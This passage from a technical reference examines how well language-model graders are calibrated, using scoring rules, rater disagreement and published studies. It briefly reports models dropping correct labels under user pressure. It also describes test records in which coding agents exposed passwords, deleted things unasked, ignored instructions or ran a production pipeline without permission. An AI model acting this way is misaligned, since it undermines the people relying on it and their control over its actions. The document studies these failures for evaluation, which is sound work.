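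The floor is the same for every grader tested on the same ratings, so it doesn't affect the difference between two graders' scores, but it does limit how high their skill can be. A grader that matched the raters' shares on every item would have a skill of 1 − (average floor)/(uncertainty). If the average floor is 0.40 and the uncertainty is 0.80, the highest possible skill is 50%, so a grader with a skill of 40% has reached four-fifths of the maximum.

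Grades from a small panel tend to vary less than grades from the population it comes from. If the *R* raters are a random sample, multiplying the floor by *R*/(*R* − 1) corrects this on average. For the five raters, the floor rises from 0.40 to 0.50. That is higher than the example grader's score, so the corrected distance for this answer is negative. As with the fair score, such values are useful only when averaged over many items.

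With two raters per item, the corrected floor is half the average gap between their grades. A team that can afford only one rating for most items could therefore get a second rating for a random subset and estimate the floor from those pairs.

### Why majority labels reward overconfidence

The median of the five ratings is 4. If we use it as the only reference grade, the order of the graders reverses.

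| Grader | Mean RPS over the five raters | RPS against the median |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of 4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Example grader | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| States the raters' exact shares | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The median label gives the worst score to the grader that describes the raters perfectly.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) make the same argument about calibration in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They imagine a classifier that gives the exact share of people who choose each label. Its most likely label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But its average confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, so it looks underconfident. Reducing its calibration error would require making the shares less accurate.

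They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs were chosen because they had divided an earlier group of five raters. The table compares the share of people who chose each answer with the predictions of RoBERTa, a small language model trained for this task. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the predicted and actual shares.

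| Prediction | Expected calibration error | Average total variation distance from the shares |
|---|---|---|
| True shares | 0.25 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with rescaled logits | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The true shares have the worst calibration to the majority label of the three. Rescaling RoBERTa's logits nearly removed its calibration error but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the shares. It made both large errors and almost exactly right predictions less common.

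Calibration to a majority label also depends on how many people vote. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of giving an answer a 4 or 5. The majority will give it a 4 or 5 68% of the time with five raters, 85% with 25 and about 98% with 101. A grader calibrated for the five-rater panel would be underconfident for the 101-rater panel, even if the answers and the population of raters stayed the same.

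Majority labels are still useful for predicting a panel's decision. If a panel of five will decide by majority vote whether to publish an answer, 68% is the right probability that it will publish, even though 68% is not the share of people who think the answer is good.

Baan and colleagues suggest using total variation distance instead and describe it as a proper scoring rule. But with only a few raters per item, it can give better scores to forecasts that are too narrow, as the earth mover's distance can. For example, if 10% of people would answer "yes" to a question, a forecast of 0% differs from the share of "yes" answers in a five-person panel by 0.10 on average, while the correct forecast of 10% differs by 0.118.

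### Is the grader as good as a human rater?

Studies often compare how well a grader agrees with the pooled label to how well individual humans agree with each other. This favours the grader, because a median of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating. For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues hold out each human in turn and measure how well that person's ratings agree with the median of the others' ratings.

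They applied this test to the best grader from each of three earlier studies: GPT-4-turbo on summaries of code, GPT-4 on commit messages and Mistral Large on the readability of code. All three agreed with the pooled label less than the held-out humans did overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older graders.

Some graders seemed to do better than humans on the items that divided the raters most. Part of this advantage comes from how researchers select the items. If they pick items because certain raters disagreed, those raters will show poor agreement on them, whether the item was difficult or a rater made a careless mistake. The grader's errors didn't affect the selection, so the selection doesn't lower its measured performance in the same way.

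To test this, He and colleagues had a held-out human act as the grader. On contested code summaries, the human showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo in judging whether a summary covered the right content. With six or more raters, a simple way to reduce the problem is to use three to identify the contested items and the others to provide the reference grades.

### Raters who must choose one level

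Raters can also appear to disagree when they hold the same view. Suppose every rater thinks 3 and 4 are both reasonable grades for an answer, but the form accepts only one. If 70% choose 4 and 30% choose 3, the ratings look like a split opinion.

Suppose one grader also accepts both levels but always gives 3, while another accepts only 4. The second looks better because it matches 70% of the raters' grades. The first matches only 30%, even though it accepts exactly the same levels as the raters.

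Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects the choice of a grader, using nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or a comment toxic. The usual method compares ratings when raters must choose only one. Their alternative uses response sets, which contain every rating a rater considers reasonable. Graders chosen by the usual method were up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets at making the same decisions as humans about which outputs to block, or at estimating how many outputs had some property.

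In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), one standard measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first at judging the fluency of summaries, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. When a model had to choose one option and chose the negative one, the chance that it also rated the positive option as reasonable ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model.

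The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments under a range of assumptions about how people settle doubtful cases. The gap between the methods grew as the researchers assumed more hidden doubt, so the 31% shows how bad the problem could be rather than how bad it usually is.

The easiest remedy is for the rubric to state what to do when two levels seem reasonable, for example "choose the lower one". If the ratings already exist, a team can ask raters for both a single choice and a response set on a small sample. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose graders almost as well as with complete response sets.

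### How closely do models reproduce human disagreement?

The floor gives a natural unit for measuring how close a grader comes to the raters' distribution. If we draw *m* raters at random and use their shares as a forecast, its expected squared distance from the whole population's shares is the floor divided by *m*. A grader's distance is therefore equivalent to that of

floor / squared distance

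random raters. If we treat the five raters as the whole population, the grader that is certain of a 4 is worth 0.40/0.20 = 2 raters, and the example grader is worth about 17. For a real test, we would average the floor and the distance over many items before dividing.

Li, Yu and Li (2026) use the equivalent calculation for unordered labels in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* They had 32 language models label 1,000 items from each of three ChaosNLI tasks, with each model choosing one label per item. They then compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of 100 people who did. They repeated the test with a different panel of 32 models on online comments that people had marked as toxic or not.

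| Task | Human labels that 32 models are worth |
|---|---|
| Sentence pairs from varied sources (MNLI) | 2.30 |
| Sentence pairs based on image captions (SNLI) | 3.75 |
| Choosing the better explanation (αNLI) | 3.44 |
| Toxic comments | 1.49 |

Adding more models would hardly help, because the models tend to make the same mistakes on the same items. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than four human labels on any of the three ChaosNLI tasks. A constant preference for some labels explained at most 11% of the panel's error, so correcting the overall label frequencies would leave most of it.

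These labels are not ordered, so the numbers may not apply to ordered rubrics. Each model also gave only its top label, which discarded any uncertainty in its prediction. A panel that averaged the models' predictive distributions might do better.

Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs on ordered scales. In the hate speech study by Sachdeva and Boudol, the nine models agreed with one another more than the human raters did on nine of the ten questions. On whether a comment was humiliating, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 among the models and 0.64 among the humans. The spread of ratings from a panel of models may therefore understate how much people would disagree.

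#### Emotions in text

A grader should also be less certain about items that divide people. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled from a list of 28 emotion categories. Four language models labelled every comment 40 times. The researchers compared how often people and models chose each label using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. They also measured whether the models' labels varied more on comments where the human labels varied more.

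| Source | Average divergence from the human labels | Correlation between human and model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Four language models without special training | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| RoBERTa trained on this dataset | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Each comment had so few raters that a second human panel would also diverge from the first, so part of each divergence is sampling noise. But even on comments where all the raters agreed, the language models had a divergence of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the trained RoBERTa. Much of the language models' error therefore had nothing to do with human disagreement.

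These emotion labels have no order either, but a second part of the study used ratings from 1 to 5, for example of how pleasant a sentence is. Qwen3 8B had the smallest mean absolute error of the four models, at 0.41, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini. But its pleasantness ratings correlated less strongly with the human averages, at 0.49 compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini. Qwen kept its ratings close to the middle of the scale, which avoids large errors but does little to distinguish the sentences.

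### The case for a single expert standard

When the rubric supports a defensible right grade, the grader should aim for that grade rather than try to match the raters. Suppose an answer deserves a 3 because it contains a calculation error that the rubric counts as an important gap. Four raters miss the error and give the answer a 5. The fifth finds it and gives a 3, and an expert confirms that grade by checking the calculation.

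| Grader | Mean RPS over the five raters | RPS against the expert's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of 3 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Certain of 5 | 0.40 | 2 |

The grader that repeats the raters' oversight scores far better against their grades than the one that is right. Asking more people wouldn't help if most of them would also miss the error. A developer who trained a grader to match these raters would be teaching it to miss calculation errors. For such rubrics, one careful expert is a better use of money than many quick ratings.

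The expert's grade also gives the grader's probabilities a clear meaning, because they forecast which grade the expert will choose. Baan and colleagues accept that calibrating to a single label is sound when the instructions prescribe one consistent way to judge every item.

Sometimes ordinary raters agree well enough to provide a single standard. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses written by language models, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. With so little disagreement, the average rating is a reasonable reference grade, and if a grader's score is far from it, the score is probably wrong.

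Experts can also apply a rubric in a way that others would not expect. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared model graders with the median of three experts on 1,600 summaries. The experts' median fluency grade was 5 out of 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 matched the experts' median on only 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, mostly because the models graded more strictly. If the experts define the standard, the models were wrong wherever they differed. But the rubric's wording might also support a stricter reading, and match rates can't show which reading is better.

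The pattern of the ratings gives a clue about which kind of disagreement is present. Grades of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 could easily come from small differences in strictness, while 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 suggest two opposing views. Zhang and Çöltekin measure this with an opposition index,

2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings).

On a five-level scale, the bottom two levels count as low and the top two as high. The index is 0 for the first set of grades and 0.8 for the second. The index can't prove both views are legitimate, because a single overlooked error can also move a grade from 1 to 5.

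A better test is to show the raters one another's reasons and ask them to grade the item again. The four raters who missed the calculation error would probably change their grades once they saw it, but raters who disagree about whether quoting an insult is offensive may well keep theirs. One rubric can contain both kinds of criterion, so a team might use an expert's grade for factual correctness and the full distribution of ratings for clarity or tone.

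## How well calibrated are language-model graders?

Most graders that researchers have tested are overconfident. The evidence is strongest for graders that choose the better of two answers or decide whether an answer is correct. On ordered scales, most studies record only one grade per item, so they show where grades are wrong but not whether the probabilities behind them are right.

### Choosing the better of two answers

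Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one with a subtle error. They asked each model to state its confidence in its choice, counted how many of ten runs agreed, and read the token probabilities of the verdict. The table gives results for stated confidence. Its last column gives the Brier score of the base-rate forecast, in which a model states its own overall accuracy every time.

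| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

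Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 beat their base-rate forecasts; the seven models not shown in the table did not. The two have almost the same calibration error, but DeepSeek-R1's skill is about 27%, while Qwen3-235B's is about 8%.

Changing the source of the probabilities did not make the weaker models well calibrated. GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.47 for agreement between runs and 0.45 for token probabilities. Mistral-Nemo's error was smallest for token probabilities, but it was still 0.65.

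Some of these errors may come from how the test counts a correct choice. Random guessing would be right half the time, but Mistral-Nemo was right 20% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 27%. Accuracy could fall this low if a model had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders, or if unreadable replies counted as wrong. The model's confidence in a single verdict would then be compared with a stricter measure of accuracy, and would look too high.

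Landesberg also compared stated and token probabilities that the first answer would win, on 490 pairs. Token probabilities were mostly below 0.2 or above 0.8. Where they averaged 3%, the first answer won 31% of the time. Stated probabilities were closer to the actual win rates, with an average error across bins of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. But they were unreliable in the middle of the range. Where they averaged 69%, the first answer won only 46% of the time.

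*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It converts the gap between a grader's scores for two answers into a probability that people would make the same choice as the grader. These probabilities were roughly calibrated for most combinations of grader and dataset. But the conversion uses a number fitted to human choices, and the calibration check excludes pairs that either the human or the grader called a tie.

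Large panels can also be confidently wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied panels of models on five sets of two-option questions. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, the majority of a 17-model panel disagreed with the human choice 34% of the time. They ranked the decisions by several warning signs, such as disagreement within the panel and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Even in the half ranked least risky, 19.5% of decisions differed from the human choice. Some of those differences reflect disagreement among people.

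### Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models decide whether students' science answers met a rubric item. The answers came from three datasets containing more than 22,000 responses in total. This task is closer to rubric grading than choosing between two answers is, although each decision is still yes or no.

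| Source of confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, from 1 to 10 | 0.166 | 0.223 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.229 | 0.241 |
| Token probabilities | 0.235 | 0.244 |

The models were right between 69% and 78% of the time, depending on the dataset and model size, but 86% of the stated and token confidences were above 0.8. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases.

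The paper reports average results for 18 combinations of dataset, model size and source of confidence. In all 18, the graders' confidence had a worse Brier score than using their average accuracy as the probability for every decision. For example, the larger models' stated confidence on the SciEntsBank dataset scored 0.183, while using their average accuracy of 78.3% each time would have scored 0.170.

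The confidences still had some value, because they ranked the decisions better than chance. For the larger models, token probabilities had the worst calibration on all three datasets but were the best at separating right from wrong decisions on two of them. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, found that the token probabilities of one smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, were instead the worst at separating right from wrong grades. They calculated those probabilities for the label alone, without any reasoning before it.

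Models also give wrong grades with near-certainty when they judge whether a document is relevant to a search. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), every model's average token confidence exceeded 95% on both wrong and right yes-or-no labels. The pattern was similar on a graded relevance scale.

### Four levels of scientific confidence

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, by Koneru, Joe and colleagues, comes closest to the verification this reference describes. The researchers used the RPS to score models' probabilities over an ordered scale. The scale came from the US National Climate Assessment, whose expert authors label their confidence in each main finding as low, medium, high or very high. The researchers asked 19 open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, to predict the label for each of 770 claims from the assessment,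 and calculated the probability of each label from the model's logits.

Each model saw each claim in 16 conditions, which combined four amounts of evidence with four kinds of user message. The model saw the claim alone or with one, two or three additions, made in this order: a description of the evidence, the research gaps, and the authors' explanation of their confidence. The user said nothing about the answer, asserted a wrong label, questioned the right label, or said experts disagreed with the right label. The wrong label was always at an end of the scale, two or three levels from the right one.

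#### Scores to beat

The experts rated 172 claims very high, 415 high, 170 medium and 13 low. The base-rate forecast therefore gives every claim probabilities of 0.223, 0.539, 0.221 and 0.017. Its RPS equals the uncertainty, which is the sum over the three cuts, 0.017 + 0.181 + 0.173 = 0.371.

| Forecast for every claim | Accuracy | Mean RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 53.9% | 0.371 |
| Certain of "high" | 53.9% | 0.478 |
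| 25% for each label | 25% by guessing | 0.495 |
| Certain of the wrong label the user argues for | 0% | 2.240 |

Koneru and colleagues plot the RPS for a selection of models but don't print the values or compare them with a base-rate forecast. That comparison is needed because some of the models were less accurate than a constant answer. Always answering "high" on the four-level scale would be right 53.9% of the time. With only the claim and no pressure, Mistral-7B was right 52.9% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 50.5% and Llama-3.1-8B 31.8%. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2%, both with no pressure and when the user cited experts. It could have produced this pattern by answering "high" for almost every claim.

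#### What user pressure did

When the user cited experts who disagreed, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the bare claims fell from 52.9% to 4.3%. More evidence helped some models but not others. The table shows the models' accuracy when the user cited these experts.

| Model | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps too | With the authors' explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
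| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B did worse after reading about the evidence and worse still after reading about the research gaps, perhaps because the gaps made the user's doubts more plausible. Gemma's RPS rose at both steps, so its probabilities also moved farther from the experts' labels. The recovery in the last column is less impressive because the authors' explanation often uses the same standard terms as the labels. Two of the four models still did worse than always answering "high".

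#### How certain the wrong answers were

The spread of the distributions shows that at least one model was both wrong and confident. The researchers numbered the labels from 0 to 3 and calculated each distribution's variance, which is half the average squared distance between two random draws. If the most likely label has probability *m*, two draws differ with probability at least 1 − *m*, and draws that differ are at least one level apart. The variance is therefore at least (1 − *m*)/2, so *m* is at least 1 minus twice the variance.

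Gemma-3-4B's average variance stayed between 0.073 and 0.092 across conditions, so its most likely label had an average probability of at least 82%. Yet when the user cited experts and the model saw only the claim, that label was wrong for all 770 claims. At any cut between the wrong label and the right one, the forecast cumulative probability was off by at least the probability given to the wrong label. The mean RPS was therefore at least 0.66, worse than the base-rate forecast's 0.371.

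Mistral-7B was much less certain, with a variance of 0.52 to 0.56, slightly above the base-rate forecast's 0.51. When a distribution is this flat, a modest change in the probabilities can change which label is most probable. Mistral-7B's fall to 4.3% accuracy may therefore exaggerate how far its probabilities moved, and only its RPS could show by how much.

The study covers one subject and small to medium-sized open models, and it applies harsher pressure than most graders face. But a grader may well read text that argues for a particular grade, for example when a student praises their own work in an essay or an AI agent does so in a report.

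### Where single grades drift

Other studies of ordered scales collect only the grade, so they can't test calibration directly. But a consistent error in the grades suggests that any probabilities centred on them may be wrong too.

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four models score drawings of a clock face, which are commonly used to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The test set had 597 drawings, about 100 at each level.

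| Model | Mean absolute error | Within one level | Share of good drawings (4 or 5) graded 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 31% |

GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. The researchers call this a central tendency effect, meaning the models avoid the ends of the scale.

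Any imperfect grader will show some drift towards the middle, because it can only err upwards on a 0 and downwards on a 5. A fairer test is to compare the drift with another imperfect grader's. An image model trained on such drawings made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. So the effect seems real, but smaller than the errors at the ends of the scale suggest.

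GPT-5 also had trouble telling the levels apart at the top of the scale. It gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. Raising its high grades would not fix this, because the drawings it gave a 5 were no more likely to be perfect than those it gave a 4. At the bottom, its zeros were reliable but too rare, and only two went to drawings that deserved a 1.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. Adding 30 example drawings raised GPT-5's accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0. Removing the medical language, which might have been making the model cautious, lowered accuracy on the best drawings to 5%.

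Some graders score too high or too low instead of drifting towards the middle. The direction of the error depends on the model and the task, so a user can't assume it in advance. When Girrbach and colleagues had models rate chatbot responses from 1 to 10, the better responses nearly always averaged high grades, often above 8, and the worse ones scored only slightly lower. In Lyu and Thompson's study of workplace tasks, most graders were too strict. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found both errors in ratings of papers submitted to the same machine-learning conference, where Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.81 points above the human reviewers and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.54 below them.

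#### Grades that depend on the layout of the prompt

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. They rearranged the prompts without changing their meaning by reversing the numbering of the levels, reordering the examples, or moving the examples after the sentence to be rated. They set the models to pick the most likely token each time.

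Every change altered some of every model's ratings. The smallest effect was on GPT-5.4, which changed 8.5% of its ratings when the numbering was reversed. The largest was on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed 61.5% of its ratings across the three placements of the examples. Putting all the examples after the sentence cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

These results show that probabilities based on repeated runs of one prompt can overstate a grader's certainty. At a temperature of 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each of the 200 sentences the same way in both runs of the same prompt, so counting those runs would give every rating a probability of 100%. Reversing the numbering changed 10.5% of its ratings. At least one of two differing ratings must be wrong, so the model's average error rate over the two prompts is at least 5%. Running the grader with several layouts would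 include this variation in its distribution.

Accurate graders did not always give stable ratings. In tests on smaller models, writing the labels as words instead of numbers raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points but increased by 59.5 percentage points the share of ratings that changed when the labels were reordered. Of the prompt and model settings tested, only using fewer levels consistently improved both accuracy and stability.

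### How wide an honest interval has to be

Another measure of a grader's uncertainty is how wide an interval must be to capture the reference grade 90% of the time. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such intervals with conformal prediction in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used half of each dataset to learn how the grader's token logits relate to human ratings, then tested the intervals on the other half. Haas and colleagues use the same technique to build sets of plausible levels from the RPS. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results for one of the nine methods that Sheng, Liu and colleagues compared, on a scale from 1 to 5, where the widest possible interval has a width of 4.

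| What GPT-4o mini graded | Average width | Share containing the human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of summaries | 1.15 | 94% |
| Fluency of summaries | 1.44 | 93% |
| Relevance of summaries | 2.09 | 91% |
| Coherence of summaries | 2.87 | 93% |
| Reasoning on mathematics problems | 3.53 | 96% |
| Reasoning on reading questions that need arithmetic | 3.82 | 97% |

An interval 3.82 levels wide rules out almost no scores. The reasoning datasets have only about 200 items each, so the method has few examples to learn from. But even with 1,600 summaries, the intervals for coherence cover most of the scale.

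The high coverage is not evidence that GPT-4o mini is calibrated, because the method widens the intervals until they cover enough of the human ratings. Even a useless grader would get good coverage this way. The widths are more informative, but they also depend on how varied the ratings are. If nearly every summary is rated 5 for consistency, a narrow interval near the top of the scale will cover most of the ratings even if the grader ignores the summaries. Comparing the widths with those of a base-rate forecast would show whether narrow intervals come from the grader's skill or from the lack of variety in the ratings.

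### Predicting another model's grades

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* that models have a latent ability to predict how a judge will score their answers. They call the accuracy of these predictions calibration. They tested base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Qwen3-4B-Base answered a prompt and predicted the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 would give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

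Their measure is (1 − *e*/9)², where *e* is the mean absolute error over the five scores. It measures the accuracy of predicted scores, not probabilities. Qwen averaged 0.63 on one dataset, which implies an average error of at least 1.8 levels. Brief training on 160 examples raised the average to 0.73, which implies an error of at least 1.3 levels.

Before training, the five of ten digits that Qwen gave the highest token probabilities included GPT-5.4's score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits chosen at random. That baseline is too low, because always naming GPT-5.4's five most common scores would also beat 50% unless GPT-5.4 used all ten equally often. Training improved Qwen's predictions at the ends of the scale, which a constant guess could not do. But every reference score came from a language model, so the results can't show whether either model's scores match human judgement.

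### Which results cover recent models?

Studies that collected probabilities on ordered scales have mostly used older or smaller models. Koneru and colleagues used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Sheng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and two open models. The studies that used GPT-5.4 to grade clock drawings, film reviews or papers collected single grades rather than probabilities. All these models had successors by December 2026.

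*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on a different task. It asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the chance that their answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among the four options and always stating 25%.

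The best scores are less impressive when compared with a base-rate forecast. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so stating 82.7% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.143. Measured against that, the model's skill was 28%. The one human volunteer answered only 70.5% correctly but had a Brier score of 0.105 and a skill of about 50%. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. A model could gain some skill by recognising those questions and stating 25%, even if it couldn't tell right from wrong answers among the rest.

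Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories of question, so not all recent models are overconfident. It is not known whether the same holds when they grade others' work against a rubric.

### The missing split

Few of these studies compare probabilities with a base-rate forecast. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) does, for models choosing among four actions at 135 points in medical cases. Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each action, had the best Brier score, 0.610. Using the base rates of a separate set of cases gave 0.730, so Jev's skill was 16%. But Jev's log score was slightly worse than that of the base rates, at 1.371 against 1.347. GPT Sol was the best at choosing the action, so the choice of model would depend on whether the user needed probabilities.

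No published study appears to have split the RPS of a language-model grader on a quality or severity rubric into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The table shows what the main studies of ordered scales measured instead.

| Study | Scale | Source of probabilities | Reference | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koneru and colleagues | 4 levels of confidence | Label tokens | Expert authors | Accuracy, RPS, variance |
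| Sheng and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Grade tokens | Human ratings | Interval width and coverage |
| Zhang and colleagues, clock drawings | 0 to 5 | None | Human scores | Absolute error, error at each level |
| Wang and colleagues, film reviews | 5 levels | None | Dataset labels | Share of ratings that change |
| Zhang and colleagues, self-evaluation | 0 to 9 | Score tokens | GPT-5.4 | Closeness of scores |

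The closest work applies Murphy's decomposition to a yes-or-no outcome, whether a model's own answer is correct. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) does this for several kinds of self-assessment, after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence with a classifier that reads the model's internal state. The classifier had almost no reliability error and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (higher resolution), while stated confidence was too high.

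The split would need no new kind of data, because Koneru and colleagues calculated a full distribution for every claim in every condition, which is enough to measure reliability and resolution at each cut. With 770 claims, the estimates should be usable at the two upper cuts. At the lowest cut, only 13 claims have the label "low", which is far too few to check whether a stated 2% chance is right.

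## What changes when the scale measures severity of harm?

Verifying a grader of harm differs from verifying a grader of quality in three ways. Grading a dangerous record too low is worse than grading a harmless one too high, because a reviewer may never see the dangerous record but only loses time on the harmless one. The top levels are rare, so a test set contains few examples of them. Users also tend to act at a threshold, for example by sending every record graded 7 or higher to a human, so the probability that a grade reaches that threshold can matter more than the probabilities for the other thresholds.

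### How sixteen models graded coding sessions

In Apollo Research's July 2026 study, 16 models graded 2,904 records of coding sessions, each with an inserted failure such as an exposed password, an unwanted deletion or an ignored instruction. Each grader was given the kind of failure to look for, but not its location or intended severity.

Claude Opus 4.8 ordered the records best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the reference grades. GPT-5.5 had the smallest mean absolute error of any single model, 0.90 levels. The same model's error could differ by up to about 0.9 levels between kinds of failure, and most models graded ignored instructions least accurately.

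The models differed in strictness, which on a harm scale means tending to give high grades. The table compares the agent that ran a production pipeline without permission to one that saved a website token in a configuration file. The second agent had correctly noted that tokens of this type are public by design.

| Grader | Production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference grade | 8 | 2 |
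| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both sessions and Opus 4.8 would flag neither, even though Opus 4.8 put them in the right order. A threshold chosen for one grader may not suit another, so a team that switches to a newer model should recheck its threshold. In the hate speech study by Sachdeva and Boudol, models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to give high ratings only to more hateful comments (correlation 0.52).

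Averaging the grades of different models worked better than running one model repeatedly. The average of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85 levels, and the best group of three had an error of 0.82. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose and evaluated the best groups on the same records.

Averaging repeated runs of one model doesn't remove its bias, but averaging different models can, if their biases are in opposite directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the public token 1 and Opus 4.8 graded it 3, and their average matches the reference grade of 2. Averaging can't help when all the models err in the same direction, as they did on the production run. Models from the same company often make similar errors. The correlation between two models' errors was as high as 0.78 among the Claude models, and it was 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The best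 groups all combined models from different companies.

Apollo Research uses "calibration" to mean closeness to the reference grades. Its graders gave single numbers instead of probabilities, so the study could not measure whether probabilities were calibrated. Models also produced the reference grades, so an error of 0.90 levels is the distance between two sets of model judgements.

### Why an overall score barely registers the top level

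Only 45 of the 2,904 records (1.55%) had a reference grade of 10, so the uncertainty at the cut between 9 and 10 is 0.0155 × 0.9845 = 0.0153. At a cut that divides the records in half, it would be 0.25.

Suppose a grader gives level 10 a probability of zero on every record. Its Brier score at the top cut is 1 for the 45 catastrophic records and 0 for the rest, so failing completely at this cut adds only the average, 0.0155, to its mean RPS. The RPS of a single grade is its absolute error, and GPT-5.5's single grades have a mean RPS of 0.90, so the addition is less than 2% of that.

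A grader that rated all 45 catastrophes a 9 could make up the loss by being one level closer on 45 of the other 2,859 records. Rating them all a 7 would triple the loss, but only to an average of 0.046 per record.

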